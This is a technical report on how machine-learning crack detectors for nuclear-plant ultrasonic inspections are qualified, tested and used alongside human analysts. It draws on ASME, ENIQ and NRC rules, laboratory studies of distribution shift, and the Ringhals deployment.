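Procedures must pass a harder test than inspectors do. ASME originally accepted a procedure once one inspector had passed with it, but with some procedures only one person could pass. The code now requires a procedure to pass the equivalent of three personnel test sets and detect every flaw in them. In practice this means detecting 30 or more flaws without a miss, which is enough to support a probability of detection of at least 90% with 95% confidence for flaws like those in the trial.

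A learned detector doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Appendix VIII treats analysis software as part of the equipment but requires anyone who interprets signals to qualify as personnel, and a detector that screens data does some of that interpretation. The personnel test would be too lenient for a model, which has no equivalent of the training and experience that justify a short screening test. A weak model that passes by luck can also miss the same kind of crack at every plant that uses it, whereas a weak inspector affects only the plants where that person works. The procedure test is the better starting point, though its 30 flaws would still provide little evidence of how the model performs on rare kinds of crack.

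Performance demonstration has not eliminated missed flaws. PNNL cites the North Anna plant in Virginia, where workers preparing a weld for repair found five cracks that an in-service inspection had not detected.

### How the code becomes binding

ASME's code is a voluntary standard, but the NRC makes it legally binding in the US through incorporation by reference, naming the editions it accepts in section 50.55a of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Plant owners must then follow the code's provisions, subject to any conditions the NRC adds where it considers them too weak or unnecessarily strict. A September 1999 revision of section 50.55a made Appendix VIII mandatory, ten years after ASME published it.

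The NRC (2024) adopted the 2021 edition of the code, effective 30 September 2024. In *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (February 2026), it proposed adding the 2023 edition and invited comments until 28 April. The newer edition becomes binding only through a final rule. Owners can also ask the NRC to approve an alternative to a particular requirement, or use an ASME code case (an optional alternative) that the NRC has accepted. A plant could therefore adopt a new way of qualifying software without waiting for a new edition, but it would still need the NRC's agreement if the method departed from the code.

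### The European written case

In Europe, qualification starts with the plant operator specifying the component, the flaws that the inspection must find and the performance it must achieve. The operator or its inspection company then writes the procedure and the technical justification. An independent qualification body assesses both documents and decides which trials to hold. ENIQ allows this body to be an outside organisation, a permanent unit within the utility or a panel assembled for one job. A unit within the utility needs safeguards against commercial pressure.

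Trials can include only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur, and the technical justification addresses this limitation. It lists every feature of the equipment, component and flaw that could influence the result, then identifies those with a significant effect, called the essential parameters. For an ultrasonic inspection, these might include the beam angle and the tilt of the crack. A trial can then concentrate on the least favourable tilts, and the technical justification extends the result to easier cracks. The qualification is valid only within the stated range of each essential parameter.

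ENIQ recommends testing the procedure and equipment separately from the people. The procedure usually goes through an open trial, in which the team may know about the flaws but must fully explain its results to the qualification body, which helps to locate weaknesses. Personnel may then take a blind trial, in which the body conceals the identification marks on the test pieces, supervises all the work and stops participants from taking data away. ENIQ advises particular care with equipment that has electronic memory. This precaution is essential for machine learning because a developer who obtained the test data could train the next model on it.

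The qualification body may limit a certificate, for example to detecting flaws but not measuring their size. ENIQ considers qualification impossible if nobody can specify the type and position of the flaws to look for. A certificate for a learned detector therefore can't reasonably cover every anomaly in its data, even if the vendor describes the product that broadly.

### What Recommended Practice 13 changes

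ENIQ keeps this framework for machine learning but changes what the technical justification must contain. The justification must describe the training data and the chosen algorithm, with enough detail about the algorithm for the qualification body to assess how it might fail. The training data should cover the whole inspection specification, contain enough representative flaws and harmless signals, and be free of bias that could affect the result. Developers must disclose any simulated or altered signals. Physical reasoning can still support a claim that these signals resemble real ones.

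The next step is to keep the training, test and qualification data independent. ENIQ treats this independence as an influential parameter in its own right. Checking for duplicate files is not enough to establish it. If one scan of a crack is in the training data and another is in the qualification data, the model may pass by recognising that crack.

The developer then supplies experimental evidence, such as a POD curve or a plot of detections against false calls at different thresholds. ENIQ also asks how much the result depends on the particular training set. The developer can check this with cross-validation, training several models, each with a different part of the data left out, and testing each model on the part left out. Large differences between the models' results suggest that a different collection of cracks could have produced a noticeably better or worse detector.

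After training, the developer freezes the model and the qualification body tests that version. ENIQ recommends one blind trial instead of the usual open and blind trials, because the operator's skill matters less and the developer should not know the test data in advance. However, EPRI Journal reports that the Swedish qualification of the detector used at Ringhals had both an open and a blind stage. To pass, the model may have to detect every flaw at or above the target size. The trial can also include smaller flaws that the model need not find, to show how much margin it has.

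Combining the trials may reduce the number of mock-ups, though ENIQ expects that models may need additional flaws. A drawback is that after a miss, the qualification body may know only that the model failed, because a network usually can't give a reliable explanation. An inspector in an open trial can explain why a signal looked harmless, and the body can then correct the procedure.

ENIQ also widens the definition of a worst-case flaw. Cracks that produce weak or confusing signals are still difficult for physical reasons, but flaw types that were rare in the training data may be difficult too. A model may miss an indication that any human inspector would recognise, which ENIQ regards as a sign of overfitting. The qualification body therefore needs to know what was in the training set so that it can choose suitable test flaws. Even a complete inventory may not be enough, because the developer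 and the body may both overlook a feature that affects the network's output, such as the condition at the end of the tubes that produced many false calls in EPRI's 2022 trial.

ENIQ recommends monitoring the false-call rate after qualification, and for that the operator needs a baseline from comparable sound metal. EPRI's field trials produced an average flag rate of about 3%, so the 13% it saw on data from an unusual setup would have stood out. The operator also needs to decide in advance what to do when the rate rises. If the model screens data for analysts, the cautious response is for them to read the complete record until someone finds the cause.

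Recommended Practice 13 excludes models that continue learning during use. ASTM's guide E3327, which covers software that helps inspectors find defects in digital radiographs, also excludes them.

### Whether performance carries over to the plant

ENIQ writes that a model's performance is directly observable during qualification and "expected to carry on unaltered" in the actual inspection, whereas the results of even highly experienced human inspectors vary. This is an advantage for the model, because inspectors may concentrate harder in an examination than on a night shift.

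But a fixed model does not imply a fixed detection rate. Divide the flaws into types, and let pᵢ be the chance that the model detects a flaw of type i, and wᵢ the share of flaws that belong to that type. The overall detection rate is

POD = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Suppose a model finds 99% of a familiar type of crack and 60% of an unfamiliar one. If 90% of the flaws in the trial are familiar, its probability of detection (POD) is about 95%. At a plant where the two types are equally common, the same model has a POD of about 80%. Freezing the model doesn't control how common each type is. It doesn't fully hold the detection rate for each type constant either, because a different probe, surface condition or scan speed can change the signals from the flaws.

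ENIQ acknowledges in the same document that performance should deteriorate on data that the training set did not represent well, so its expectation of unaltered performance is reasonable only if the plant's data resemble the trial data. Essential parameters offer a way to enforce this condition. US procedures must already specify the instrument, probe frequency, scan pattern, maximum scan speed, and the type and maximum length of the probe cable. A developer could vary each of these in tests and state the range within which the model still works. It is harder to account for a regularity in the data that the network may depend on but nobody has thought to list.

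ENIQ sometimes permits qualification without a new practical trial, for instance when a model has already worked in similar settings and the applicant can show that its input data have not changed. An operator can check this fairly well for sound metal by comparing thousands of signals from the old and new settings. It usually can't do the same for cracks, because a plant may have none on record, so the exemption also requires a physical argument that cracks would produce the same signals in both settings.

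New kinds of damage are the clearest case where past performance may not carry over. When nickel-alloy components began cracking in the 2000s, EPRI had to build new mock-ups and help develop suitable inspection techniques. According to the 2013 NRC report, more new forms of damage were likely, but Appendix VIII had no rules for adding them to the test sets. Experienced inspectors may also miss an unfamiliar crack, but they can notice that a signal looks odd and ask for another scan. A detector trained only to separate known flaws from known harmless signals may give the same signal a low score and fail to flag it.

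### Requalifying a model after an update

Under ENIQ's general rules, a certificate for a procedure or piece of equipment stays valid indefinitely unless the procedure, the equipment or a mandatory code changes. Editorial corrections need no new assessment, but the qualification body must assess every technical change and decide whether to extend the certificate or require more tests. Retraining is a technical change, even when the architecture, user interface and product name stay the same.

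Certificates for human inspectors usually expire. The NRC has required inspectors at the two lower certification levels to recertify every three years, and its 2026 proposal would extend this to five because regular hands-on practice has maintained their skills. A frozen model's performance on the same flaws doesn't decline with time, so there is less reason to retest it on them after five years. But the plant may have changed its scanning equipment or developed new damage in the meantime, and without an expiry date on the certificate, no check for such changes is scheduled. ENIQ requires the operator and qualification body to revisit the evidence if experience at the site conflicts with the qualification, but they may learn of missed flaws late.

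In US practice, inspection companies have requalified revised software either by testing it on a smaller set of flaws or by analysing the revision. Both methods suit conventional programs, where an engineer can often read the changed code and identify what it affects. Retraining can alter every parameter in a network, and the new version may miss cracks that the old one found, even if it performs better overall. A small test could easily fail to reveal this. For example, if the new version no longer detects a type that makes up 5% of flaws, a random set of ten flaws has about a 60% chance of including none of that type.

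Running both versions on all the archived data and having experts examine every disagreement would be more informative. It would cost little compared with making new mock-ups, because the recordings already exist. It would expose lost detections among known flaws, but not mistakes that both versions share. The qualification body would also need to hold back some data permanently. ENIQ allows it to give candidates their success statistics from a blind trial, and a developer who receives a score for every version can keep whichever scores best. After enough versions, the hidden test begins to work like training data.

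Updates may come quickly. PNNL, which is evaluating commercial detectors for the NRC, received one model for welds between different metals from a vendor in April 2025 and a second in July. PNNL also judges that machine-learning systems are nearly able to pass the performance demonstration for reactor-head penetrations. If qualification takes longer than the interval between versions, plants would be left using old models or the qualification body would face pressure to shorten its tests.

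The US industry has not settled how to handle this. EPRI (2025) reported in February that it was working on a qualification protocol. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists presentations on developing the protocol and on the NRC's perspective at the regulator's annual technical meeting with industry in January. In August, EPRI Journal still described a process for requalifying a detector "whenever the algorithm changes" as yet to be built, in coordination with regulators and code-writing bodies.

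The NRC also faces the question of who should write the guidance. An NRC working group on AI has observed that, without guidance, applicants and evaluators struggle to judge whether an application is complete. The group asked the industry whether it would prefer NRC guidance or an industry-led approach. EPRI is a natural choice to write the test procedure because of its experience with performance demonstration. But EPRI also helped develop the reactor-head detector, so somebody else should set the pass marks and control the hidden flaws when that detector or a competing one is being qualified.

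According to EPRI Journal, EPRI's detector supports oversight of inspections at three US plants, and regulators, including the NRC, have observed this work in the field.

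## How machine-learning detectors have performed on specimens with known flaws

Researchers usually test a detector on laboratory specimens long before anyone submits it for qualification. Because they know where the flaws are, they can count misses as well as hits. They can also change one condition at a time to find out what makes the detector fail. Two groups have published detailed results for ultrasonic weld inspection. Finnish researchers reported in 2019 that a network could outperform human inspectors. PNNL and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, working for the NRC, have since examined how well networks perform on specimens unlike those in their training data.

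### Virtual flaws and an early claim of superhuman detection

Virtual flaws, which EPRI used in training its reactor-head detector, turn a few cracked specimens into thousands of labelled examples. An engineer scans a real crack and compares the recording, point by point, with a recording of sound metal. The difference is the crack's own signal, f. Software then adds that signal to a recording of sound metal, b, at some other position. In simplified form:

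new signal = b + s × f

A scale factor below 1 weakens the echo so that it represents a smaller crack. The editing may leave marks in the data that a network could learn to recognise instead of the crack. Developers guard against this by also copying data from flaw-free metal to elsewhere in the scan and labelling it as flaw-free.

Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network this way in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*. They scanned one stainless steel pipe weld with three thermal fatigue cracks, which form under repeated heating and cooling and were 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. From that scan they generated 20,000 B-scans, cross-sectional images built up from neighbouring echoes. They then gave 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks, to the network and to three experienced inspectors. The paper calls the network's performance superhuman. The network found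 every crack, the smallest of which was 0.9 mm, and made no false calls. The inspectors' a90/95 values ranged from 2.7 to 5.6 mm, and all three made false calls.

This was an advance on older automated systems, which mostly flagged any echo above a fixed strength and did poorly in noisy welds. But the test images came from the same three cracks and the same weld as the training images, so the network could have succeeded by recognising those particular signals. The inspectors had also practised on similar images, though far fewer of them, and they saw only one beam angle. The network missed no cracks, so 0.9 mm is the size of the smallest crack in the test, not an a90/95.

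Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledged that three cracks cannot represent the variety of natural cracks, and they did not expect the network to work on others without further training. In a 2021 paper, three of the same researchers described the result as "human-level performance" and did not call it superhuman.

### What a network learns from its training flaws

*The Effect of Different Flaw Data to Machine Learning Powered Ultrasonic Inspection* (Koskinen, Virkkunen and colleagues, 2021) describes a later Finnish experiment that varied the training flaws. The team used a dissimilar-metal weld, which joins different metals, with five cracks of 2 to 26 mm and one 6 mm notch cut with electrical sparks. They trained the same network design on different subsets of these flaws, scaling the signals down to as little as 40% of their original strength, and tested each version on all six flaws.

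| Real flaws used for training | Smallest size after scaling | a90/95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm and 3 mm cracks | 0.8 mm | 1.05 mm |
| 6 mm notch | 2.4 mm | 2.55 mm |
| 6 mm crack and 6 mm notch | 2.4 mm | 3.45 mm |
| 17 mm and 26 mm cracks | 6.8 mm | 7.65 mm |

The networks usually detected flaws larger than those they had trained on but missed smaller ones, so the smallest training flaw largely determined the a90/95. The a90/95 values all come from six flaws in one weld and rely on the assumption that a weaker echo is a fair substitute for a smaller crack.

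Detection also depended on the kinds of flaws used in training. A network trained only on the notch also found the 6 mm crack, but one trained only on that crack missed most copies of the notch. Two networks that had trained on few large flaws detected a 17 mm crack only at its ends. Koskinen and colleagues suggest that the middle of the crack filled the whole window the network was examining, which had rarely happened in training.

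Training on simulated flaws worked much worse. The team simulated signals from notches 1 to 6 mm high and inserted them into the recorded weld, where they looked plausible to people. The network trained on them made 131 false calls and missed some of the largest real flaws. Leaving out the two smallest notch sizes, which people could not see in the noise, reduced the false calls to 78, but the network still missed large flaws. A simulated signal that convinces an expert may therefore be a poor training example, although this simulation was deliberately simple and a more detailed one might work better.

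The networks could also learn the background. When Koskinen and colleagues trained a network on images that each showed the whole weld, it learned that weld's pattern, which would be useless on any other weld. They corrected this by cutting the images into smaller sections.

### Real cracks in separate welds

Siljama, Koskinen and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Flaw Detection in Multi-channel Phased Array Ultrasonic Data Using Machine Learning*, ran a stricter test. For training, they recorded 16 thermal fatigue cracks in plain steel and inserted the signals into scans of welds without flaws. For the final test, they used three other welds with eight real cracks that had grown in the weld itself. A different inspector scanned these welds at another time with another machine. Scanning each crack from both sides gave 16 chances to find a crack.

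The network found the crack in seven of the 16 attempts and a human inspector in nine, one of them probably by luck. Nearly all the misses were on cracks 5 mm long or shorter. On the four longer cracks, the inspector succeeded in all eight attempts and the network in seven. The network missed a 9 mm crack on the far side of a weld, where the sound had to pass through the weld metal. The inspector knew which recordings showed the same weld from opposite sides, which may have helped with faint signals. The inspector made four false calls and the network made two.

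This is stronger evidence of roughly human performance than the 2019 test gave, although eight cracks and one inspector are too few for a precise comparison. It also shows that false-call rates can change outside the data used for development. The network's false-call rate was 2.3% on test images made with virtual flaws, but in the final test it flagged two of the ten sections without cracks, a very small sample. Both false calls occurred where the scan ran past the end of the specimen, a situation absent from the training data.

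The choice of training flaws also affected false calls. When Siljama and colleagues included cracks too small to distinguish from weld noise in the training data, the false-call rate on the virtual test rose to 14%. The labels were correct, since the cracks were real, but training on them led the network to classify ordinary noise as cracks.

Virkkunen, who worked on all three Finnish studies, is associated with Trueflaw, which makes artificial cracks and supplied the virtual-flaw software. Trueflaw also makes the commercial detector that PNNL later tested.

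### From one specimen to another

In *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (2023), Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer adapted the Finnish network design at Oak Ridge and tested it on specimens not used in training. They trained it on a stainless steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 100 mm long and reaching through 30% of the thickness. They left out images from the ends of the cuts, because wrong labels there could reduce accuracy by 20% or more. The table shows how the trained network performed when they changed the specimen, the equipment or how the images were prepared.

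| Test data | Flawed images found | Sound images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Second plate, similar saw cuts | 83% | 5% |
| Pipe with fatigue cracks and saw cuts | 89% | 14% |
| Pipe with fatigue cracks beyond the weld | 31% | 8% |
| Dissimilar-metal weld with fatigue cracks | 7% | 2% |
| Second plate, images not cropped | 0% | 0% |
| Training plate, different type of sound wave | 35% | 0% |
| Training plate, beam at 60° instead of 45° | 0% | 0% |

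Saw cuts are cheap to make, so it is encouraging that a network trained only on them flagged most images of real fatigue cracks in the first pipe. It did worse on the second pipe, where the cracks lay on the far side of the weld from the probe. The weld's grain structure weakens and scatters sound, so the images were noisier than any in the training set. The path the sound took seems to matter much more than the size of the crack. Sun and colleagues suggest that the cracks' small size also contributed, but this is a weak explanation because the network flagged only 16% of the images of the second pipe's deepest crack, which went through 66% of the wall. In the first pipe, it flagged 84% of the images of a shorter crack that was almost as deep.

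Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, report a starker contrast of the same kind. A network trained on the same plate found 262 of 270 flawed images from the first pipe and made no false calls. A network trained on that plate missed all 128 flawed images from the second pipe.

This is an example of distribution shift. Training sets the boundary between images the network classifies as flawed and those it classifies as sound. The boundary worked for cracks on the near side of a weld, but the network classified the images of far-side cracks as sound. A general description of the job would not have revealed the problem, because both specimens were stainless steel pipes with fatigue cracks. A qualification for such a detector would need to state which side of the weld the probe may scan from.

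ENIQ recommends watching the false-call rate for signs of trouble, but that rate would not have revealed some of these failures. The network made no false calls when it missed every crack in the second pipe, or when the team changed the beam angle or left the images uncropped. The cropping failure is a particular problem for a frozen model, because omitting that one step cut detection from 83% to zero even though the plate, the probe and the network's parameters stayed the same. Developers therefore need to freeze and version the image-preparation software along with the network.

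A difference between training and test data can also cause false alarms rather than missed flaws. When Sun and colleagues trained a network on data from a 60° beam and tested it on data from a 45° beam, it flagged 99% of the flawed images but also 84% of the sound ones.

### How total failure scored 73%

The network that missed all 128 flawed images still had an accuracy of 73%, because it correctly passed all 352 sound images. If v is the share of images that contain a flaw, d the detection rate and c the false-call rate, then

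accuracy = v × d + (1 − v) × (1 − c)

Here v is 128/480, or about 27%, and d and c are both zero, so accuracy is 73%. In plant data, v is close to zero, which makes accuracy even less informative.

On the dissimilar-metal weld in the table, the network found 7% of the flawed images and had an accuracy of 85%, whereas a program that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of about 89%. Anyone comparing detectors needs the detection rate and the false-call rate separately.

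Even those rates need careful interpretation when they count images instead of flaws. The 270 flawed images from the first pipe are slices through only seven flaws, so they provide much less evidence than images of 270 separate flaws would. But a detector does not need to flag every slice, since a few flags in the right place may be enough to lead an analyst to the flaw.

### More data and more varied data

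Adding similar flaws to the training set did little to solve the transfer problem. Sun and colleagues doubled the training images by including the second plate, whose saw cuts closely resembled those in the first. The detection rate on the far-side cracks rose from 31% to 95%, but the false-call rate also rose, from 8% to 50%, because the network had become more likely to flag everything, cracked or not.

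Adding a different kind of flaw to the training data worked better. A network trained only on the far-side cracks found 88% of the flawed images from the original plate but also flagged 67% of the sound ones. After the team retrained it with saw cuts from the other pipe, it found 89% of the flawed images and flagged only 9% of the sound ones.

Data augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing examples, can supply some of this variety. Elen and colleagues shifted images sideways, changed their brightness, added noise and applied filters. They measured the effect with the area under the curve of detection rate against false-call rate. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen flawed image scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For one type of network, the area was between 0.6 and 0.98 without augmentation, depending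 on the test, and augmentation appears to have raised it to between 0.97 and 0.999.

Augmentation adds information when engineers already know how a signal should vary. For instance, a crack is still a crack if it lies further along the weld or if the operator turns up the gain, and altered copies can teach the network to ignore such differences. Inserting a crack signal into scans of many different welds adds more information, because each scan contains noise that is new to the network. Welds without flaws are usually easy to obtain. But copying cannot show how an unrecorded type of crack reflects sound. Adding a signal recorded in plain steel to a scan of a weld also omits the weld's effect on that signal. Siljama and colleagues cite earlier work that found this effect negligible for their type of weld, but they still used real cracks in welds for the final test.

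EPRI hopes to generate signals with deep learning instead. *CNNP/EPRI Collaboration* (Watson, 2026) describes a planned 12-month project to produce synthetic ultrasonic data for flaws such as corrosion and notches. Watson notes that validating AI models can take petabytes of data, and that conventional simulation is slow and not always realistic. The project also aims to extrapolate beyond the recorded flaws. The extrapolated data would be the most useful synthetic data and the hardest to trust, because there would be no recordings to check it against.

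Careful preparation may also help a detector transfer between specimens without a large data set. In *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of model on about 500 labelled samples from one weld specimen and tested them on three others. They extracted compact measurements of how an echo changes as the probe moves past a reflector, rather than relying only on whole images. They report good performance across specimens, but PNNL's published abstract contains no detection or false-call rates to compare with the earlier results. They wanted a model that transfers between specimens under a given inspection procedure, which fits the Oak Ridge results, where transfer failed most severely when the probe or beam angle changed.

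### A commercial detector on dissimilar-metal welds

Besides the research networks, which were prototypes, Elen and colleagues tested a product, Trueflaw's Box, on PNNL's own mock-ups of dissimilar-metal welds. Most were pipe-to-nozzle joints 12 to 14 inches across, and two had an extra layer of weld metal over the joint. Most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks running around the pipe. The Box had not been trained on these specimens, but the team scanned each weld from both sides, following the procedure Trueflaw had used to collect its training data. They excluded scans from cast stainless steel because no procedure applied to it.

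A senior ultrasonic inspector compared each of Box's indications with the known flaws. If several indications marked the same flaw, one counted as a detection and the rest counted neither for nor against the detector. In one example, the software produced six indications for two flaws. The inspector accepted two and rejected the others, three as duplicates and one because its size was zero.

The version that PNNL received in April 2025 detected 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 37 detections out of 40. The 95% confidence bounds were 81% and 99%. Precision, the share of graded indications that marked real flaws, was 0.44, so about 47 indications were false calls. A few of these were tiny marks that may have come from real flaws, so the true precision could be slightly higher. Precision would probably be much lower in a plant, because ordinary welds contain far fewer flaws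 than mock-ups do.

Elen and colleagues also report a "false call probability" of 44%, which they define as the likelihood that the inspection will incorrectly identify flaws. This differs from the share of indications that were wrong, which was 56%, and they do not state what they divided by to get it. It may be the chance of at least one false call in a unit length of sound weld, as in other PNNL studies, but they give no unit length.

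Box was more useful than the network that found no flaws, even though its accuracy was 42% and the network's was 73%. The two figures are not comparable because the Oak Ridge team counted every flaw-free image that the network correctly passed, while PNNL calculated Box's accuracy from detections, misses and false calls alone. PNNL had no count of correct passes because Box marks locations instead of classifying images.

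Trueflaw supplied a newer version a few months later. Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that it found every flaw but had a higher false-call rate. If the test again included 40 independent flaws, a perfect score would support a POD of at least about 93% with 95% confidence, or about 86% if the 40 were really 20 flaws scanned from two sides. The improvement may also come more from a lower threshold than from better discrimination. Comparing the two versions at the same false-call rate would settle this, but Elen doesn't say how much the rate rose.

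Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) was still evaluating an AI screening tool in June 2026, according to its *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* (2026). PNNL planned to produce probability-of-detection (POD) curves, test the tool on virtual flaws and find out whether it needs retraining for individual plants.

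## Inspectors working with machine learning in studies and in plants

Tests on specimens with known flaws measure how well a detection model works on its own. In a plant, people decide what to do with the model's flags, and they also make mistakes. Whether the model improves an inspection depends on how often inspectors miss flaws without it and how their work changes when they use it.

### How inspectors perform without a model

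In 1997 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, began a series of projects called the Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry (PANI). In the first, twenty operators examined test pieces by manual ultrasonic testing (Bainbridge and McGrath, 2001, *Non-Destructive Testing*). *How NDT Companies Can Benefit From Human Factors Knowledge* (McGrath, Holstein and Bertovic, 2016) reports that operators with the same national qualifications differed in how well they detected flaws, especially on harder jobs. In the second project, better training and procedures more than doubled the detection rate in some cases where the flaw or part had a complex shape.

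HSE's *RR617 Programme for the assessment of NDT in industry. PANI 3* describes the third project, in which the team investigated why operators' results differed by studying how they make decisions and comparing their ultrasonic results with their scores on ability and personality tests. Better operators tended to score higher on mechanical comprehension and lower on cautiousness and original thinking. Operators also failed to read procedures in full and sometimes applied only part of them. A frozen model would remove this kind of variation from the part of the job it takes over.

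The error may instead arise during scanning. In the early 1990s, a European research programme tested operators in simulated industrial conditions and found that detection varied from day to day and even between morning and afternoon. Often the operators had left gaps between scan lines or let the probe lose contact with the metal, and a model can't find a crack in metal that the operator didn't scan. The researchers thought fatigue contributed to these lapses. They recommended adding 10 decibels of sensitivity during the first scan, which roughly triples the height of each echo.

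The effect of stress is less clear. McGrath and colleagues cite two studies in which time pressure or a stressful environment did not generally make inspectors perform worse. One team suggested that inspectors under pressure had simplified a complicated task and decided on the most important information.

*Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022), written for the NRC, reviews missed flaws at US plants and draws on interviews with 37 examiners. The worst case in the review was at the Palisades plant in Michigan, where workers found a leak in the reactor vessel head in November 2018. Investigators then went back through the old ultrasonic recordings and found that analysts had missed the crack in eight inspections over 11 years. The analysts had attributed its signal to the shape of the tube. Their training had concentrated on cracks that start at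 the tube's outer surface, but this one was on the inside. They had also compared each new recording only with the previous one, which hid the crack's slow growth.

A detector might have helped at Palisades and Shearon Harris, because the recordings contained the signal. It would have been little use in some of the other cases, where something went wrong before anybody interpreted the data. At North Anna, the sound probably struck the inner surface of the pipe at about 30 degrees instead of the 40 that the procedure specified, and the probes had limited ability to detect flaws there. At the Ginna plant in New York, staff had listed a weld under the wrong material, so the inspectors followed the wrong procedure. Reviewers of missed cracks at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa suspected poor contact between probe and metal.

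### How a machine's marks affect attention

The case for assistance is that it relieves monotony. EPRI's reactor-head detector flagged only about 3% of the data in field trials, and EPRI (2025) reports that review time fell from four days to about four hours in one trial and from several days to under three hours at another utility. A shorter review is also easier to finish without interruption. Some examiners told the NRC's researchers that they start reading a recording again from the beginning if interrupted, which is more practical when there is less to read.

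Marks on the data can also do harm. An analyst may accept the software's flag or size measurement without judging it independently, and may search unmarked regions less carefully. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means using a machine's answer instead of looking for the evidence oneself.

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, tested whether 70 NDT trainees, two of whom she later excluded, would accept errors in reports that supposedly came from automated software. The trainees checked the reports alongside a set of eddy-current images containing 36 flaws. Bertović had written the reports and put seven errors in them: three missed flaws, two wrong sizes and two false calls. On average, the trainees accepted 1.75 of the three misses, about one of the two wrong sizes and about one of the two false calls. The procedure required them to measure every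 flaw, but only 39% did so in the sessions she recorded. Those who accepted at least two of the misses had checked fewer flaws than the others.

The trainees' checking still reduced the number of missed flaws from three in the software's reports to an average of about two, but it made sizing less accurate. The reports gave the correct size for 31 of the 33 flaws they listed, or 94%, whereas the trainees' final figure was 87% because they changed many correct measurements. Since no group read the images without the reports, the experiment can't show whether the trainees would have found more flaws unaided.

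A study of mammography by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bertović summarises, did include that comparison. Experienced readers examined 60 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. A computer aid marked 10 of the cancers correctly, put its marks in the wrong place on 11 and left 9 unmarked. Readers using the aid detected fewer of the 20 cancers it had mismarked or left unmarked than readers working without it. The aid was far worse than any tool that would pass qualification, and cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings.

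In several of the experiments that Bertović reviews, people caught fewer of an automated aid's failures when the aid was more reliable, though another study found no such difference. If the same is true of inspection, analysts will be unlikely to catch the few cracks that a highly reliable detector misses. McGrath and colleagues recommend letting operators experience the automation's failures and learn why they happen, so that their trust matches what the automation can do.

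### When the second reader has seen the first answer

Plants often use two readers so that one can catch what the other misses. This works best when they reach their conclusions separately. A second reader who knows the first reader's answer already has an explanation for any doubtful signal and less reason to study a region the first reader passed.

Bertović also expected people to make less effort when work was checked twice. She told some participants that another inspector would repeat their work, and told others that they were checking the work of someone more experienced. The first group worked as hard as people working alone. The second did better than expected, perhaps because they were trying to make up for errors the first inspector might have made. But a hard-working checker can still accept a wrong interpretation. At Palisades, analysts accepted earlier readings of the same signal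 for years. If the eight reviews had been independent, and each had even a 50% chance of finding the crack, all eight would have missed it only once in 256 cases.

Steam generator inspection provides an older model for combining people and software. A single generator contains thousands of tubes, and inspecting them produces more eddy-current data than one analyst can read. In US practice, two teams analyse the data separately, and a third group of analysts compares the results and resolves the differences. Software can replace one of the two teams. Early programs mostly applied explicit rules about signal shape, but a learned detector would suit the arrangement equally well.

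Each side records its answer before seeing the other's, so every disagreement points to a possible error and leaves a record the plant can study later. Comparing the answers can't reveal a flaw that both sides missed, and the analysts who resolve the differences may wrongly dismiss a flaw that one side found. Bertović describes a weaker arrangement in which eddy-current software gives the inspector a finished list of flaws to check and sign. Experts in her earlier risk study rated eddy-current testing as less prone to human failure, partly because they believed the software was reliable.

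The order matters for reactor heads too. EPRI suggests its detector could support the independent second review the US industry requires, possibly with fewer qualified examiners. The two readings remain separate if the detector replaces one reader and the other works without seeing its flags. But if both human readers start from the same flags, they may miss the same unmarked crack, and the second review will add less protection than it appears to.

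### Ringhals

In 2025 Ringhals, in Sweden, became the first nuclear plant to use machine learning in a qualified ultrasonic inspection. According to Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025), Trueflaw and EPRI developed the system, the inspection company Wesdyne carried out the inspection, and the Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC) qualified the system. *PBM2*, the plant operators' specification for qualification, reproduces Swedish rules that require inspection systems for the most important components to be qualified to "reliably detect, characterise and size defects".

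Vattenfall wanted the model to screen all the data before any analyst saw them, because this would save the most time during an outage. EPRI's programme manager for the project called this "kind of an aggressive first step", according to EPRI Journal. Ringhals had no mock-ups of its own, so EPRI sent some from the United States, and SQC approved them after reviewing their technical details.

In the blind trial, the model had to find every flaw before the analysts could begin. It found them all, and the analysts then received the flagged areas and access to the complete data. Every analyst who took the test passed.

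The rule prevented the plant from relying on a model that had already missed a known flaw. But because the model had flagged every flaw, the analysts never faced one that it had missed. The trial tested how well they judged flagged areas, but not whether they would notice a crack elsewhere in the data. McGrath and colleagues recommend giving people experience of the model failing, which the trial did not do. EPRI Journal does not report how many flaws were in the trial, so readers can't calculate what detection rate the perfect score supports.

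*Qualification Process* (Hjern, 2022) sets out SQC's general rules, which predate this case. The rules require a procedure that leads everyone who follows it to the same conclusion. A frozen model meets this requirement more easily than people do, at least when deciding what to flag. The technical justification must also show that the system works well enough on types of flaw missing from the test pieces. This is much harder for a learned detector. An account from SQC of how it judged the evidence would be valuable to other countries. The detailed public accounts come from EPRI and Trueflaw, which both have an interest in the system's success.

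*Rapport om samlad strålsäkerhetsvärdering 2026 för Ringhals AB* (2026), by the Swedish nuclear regulator Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, found that Ringhals ran its in-service inspections systematically and had enough staff for them. The assessment excludes work by accredited inspection bodies, so it doesn't evaluate the screening. According to the report, Ringhals also planned longer outages in 2024 and 2025, partly to reduce stress, so nobody can work out the model's time savings from their length.

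### What a few days without a miss can show

Vattenfall used the system in two consecutive outages. At first the analysts did not trust it and reviewed all the data themselves. According to EPRI Journal, within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and the plant relied on it from the start of the second outage.

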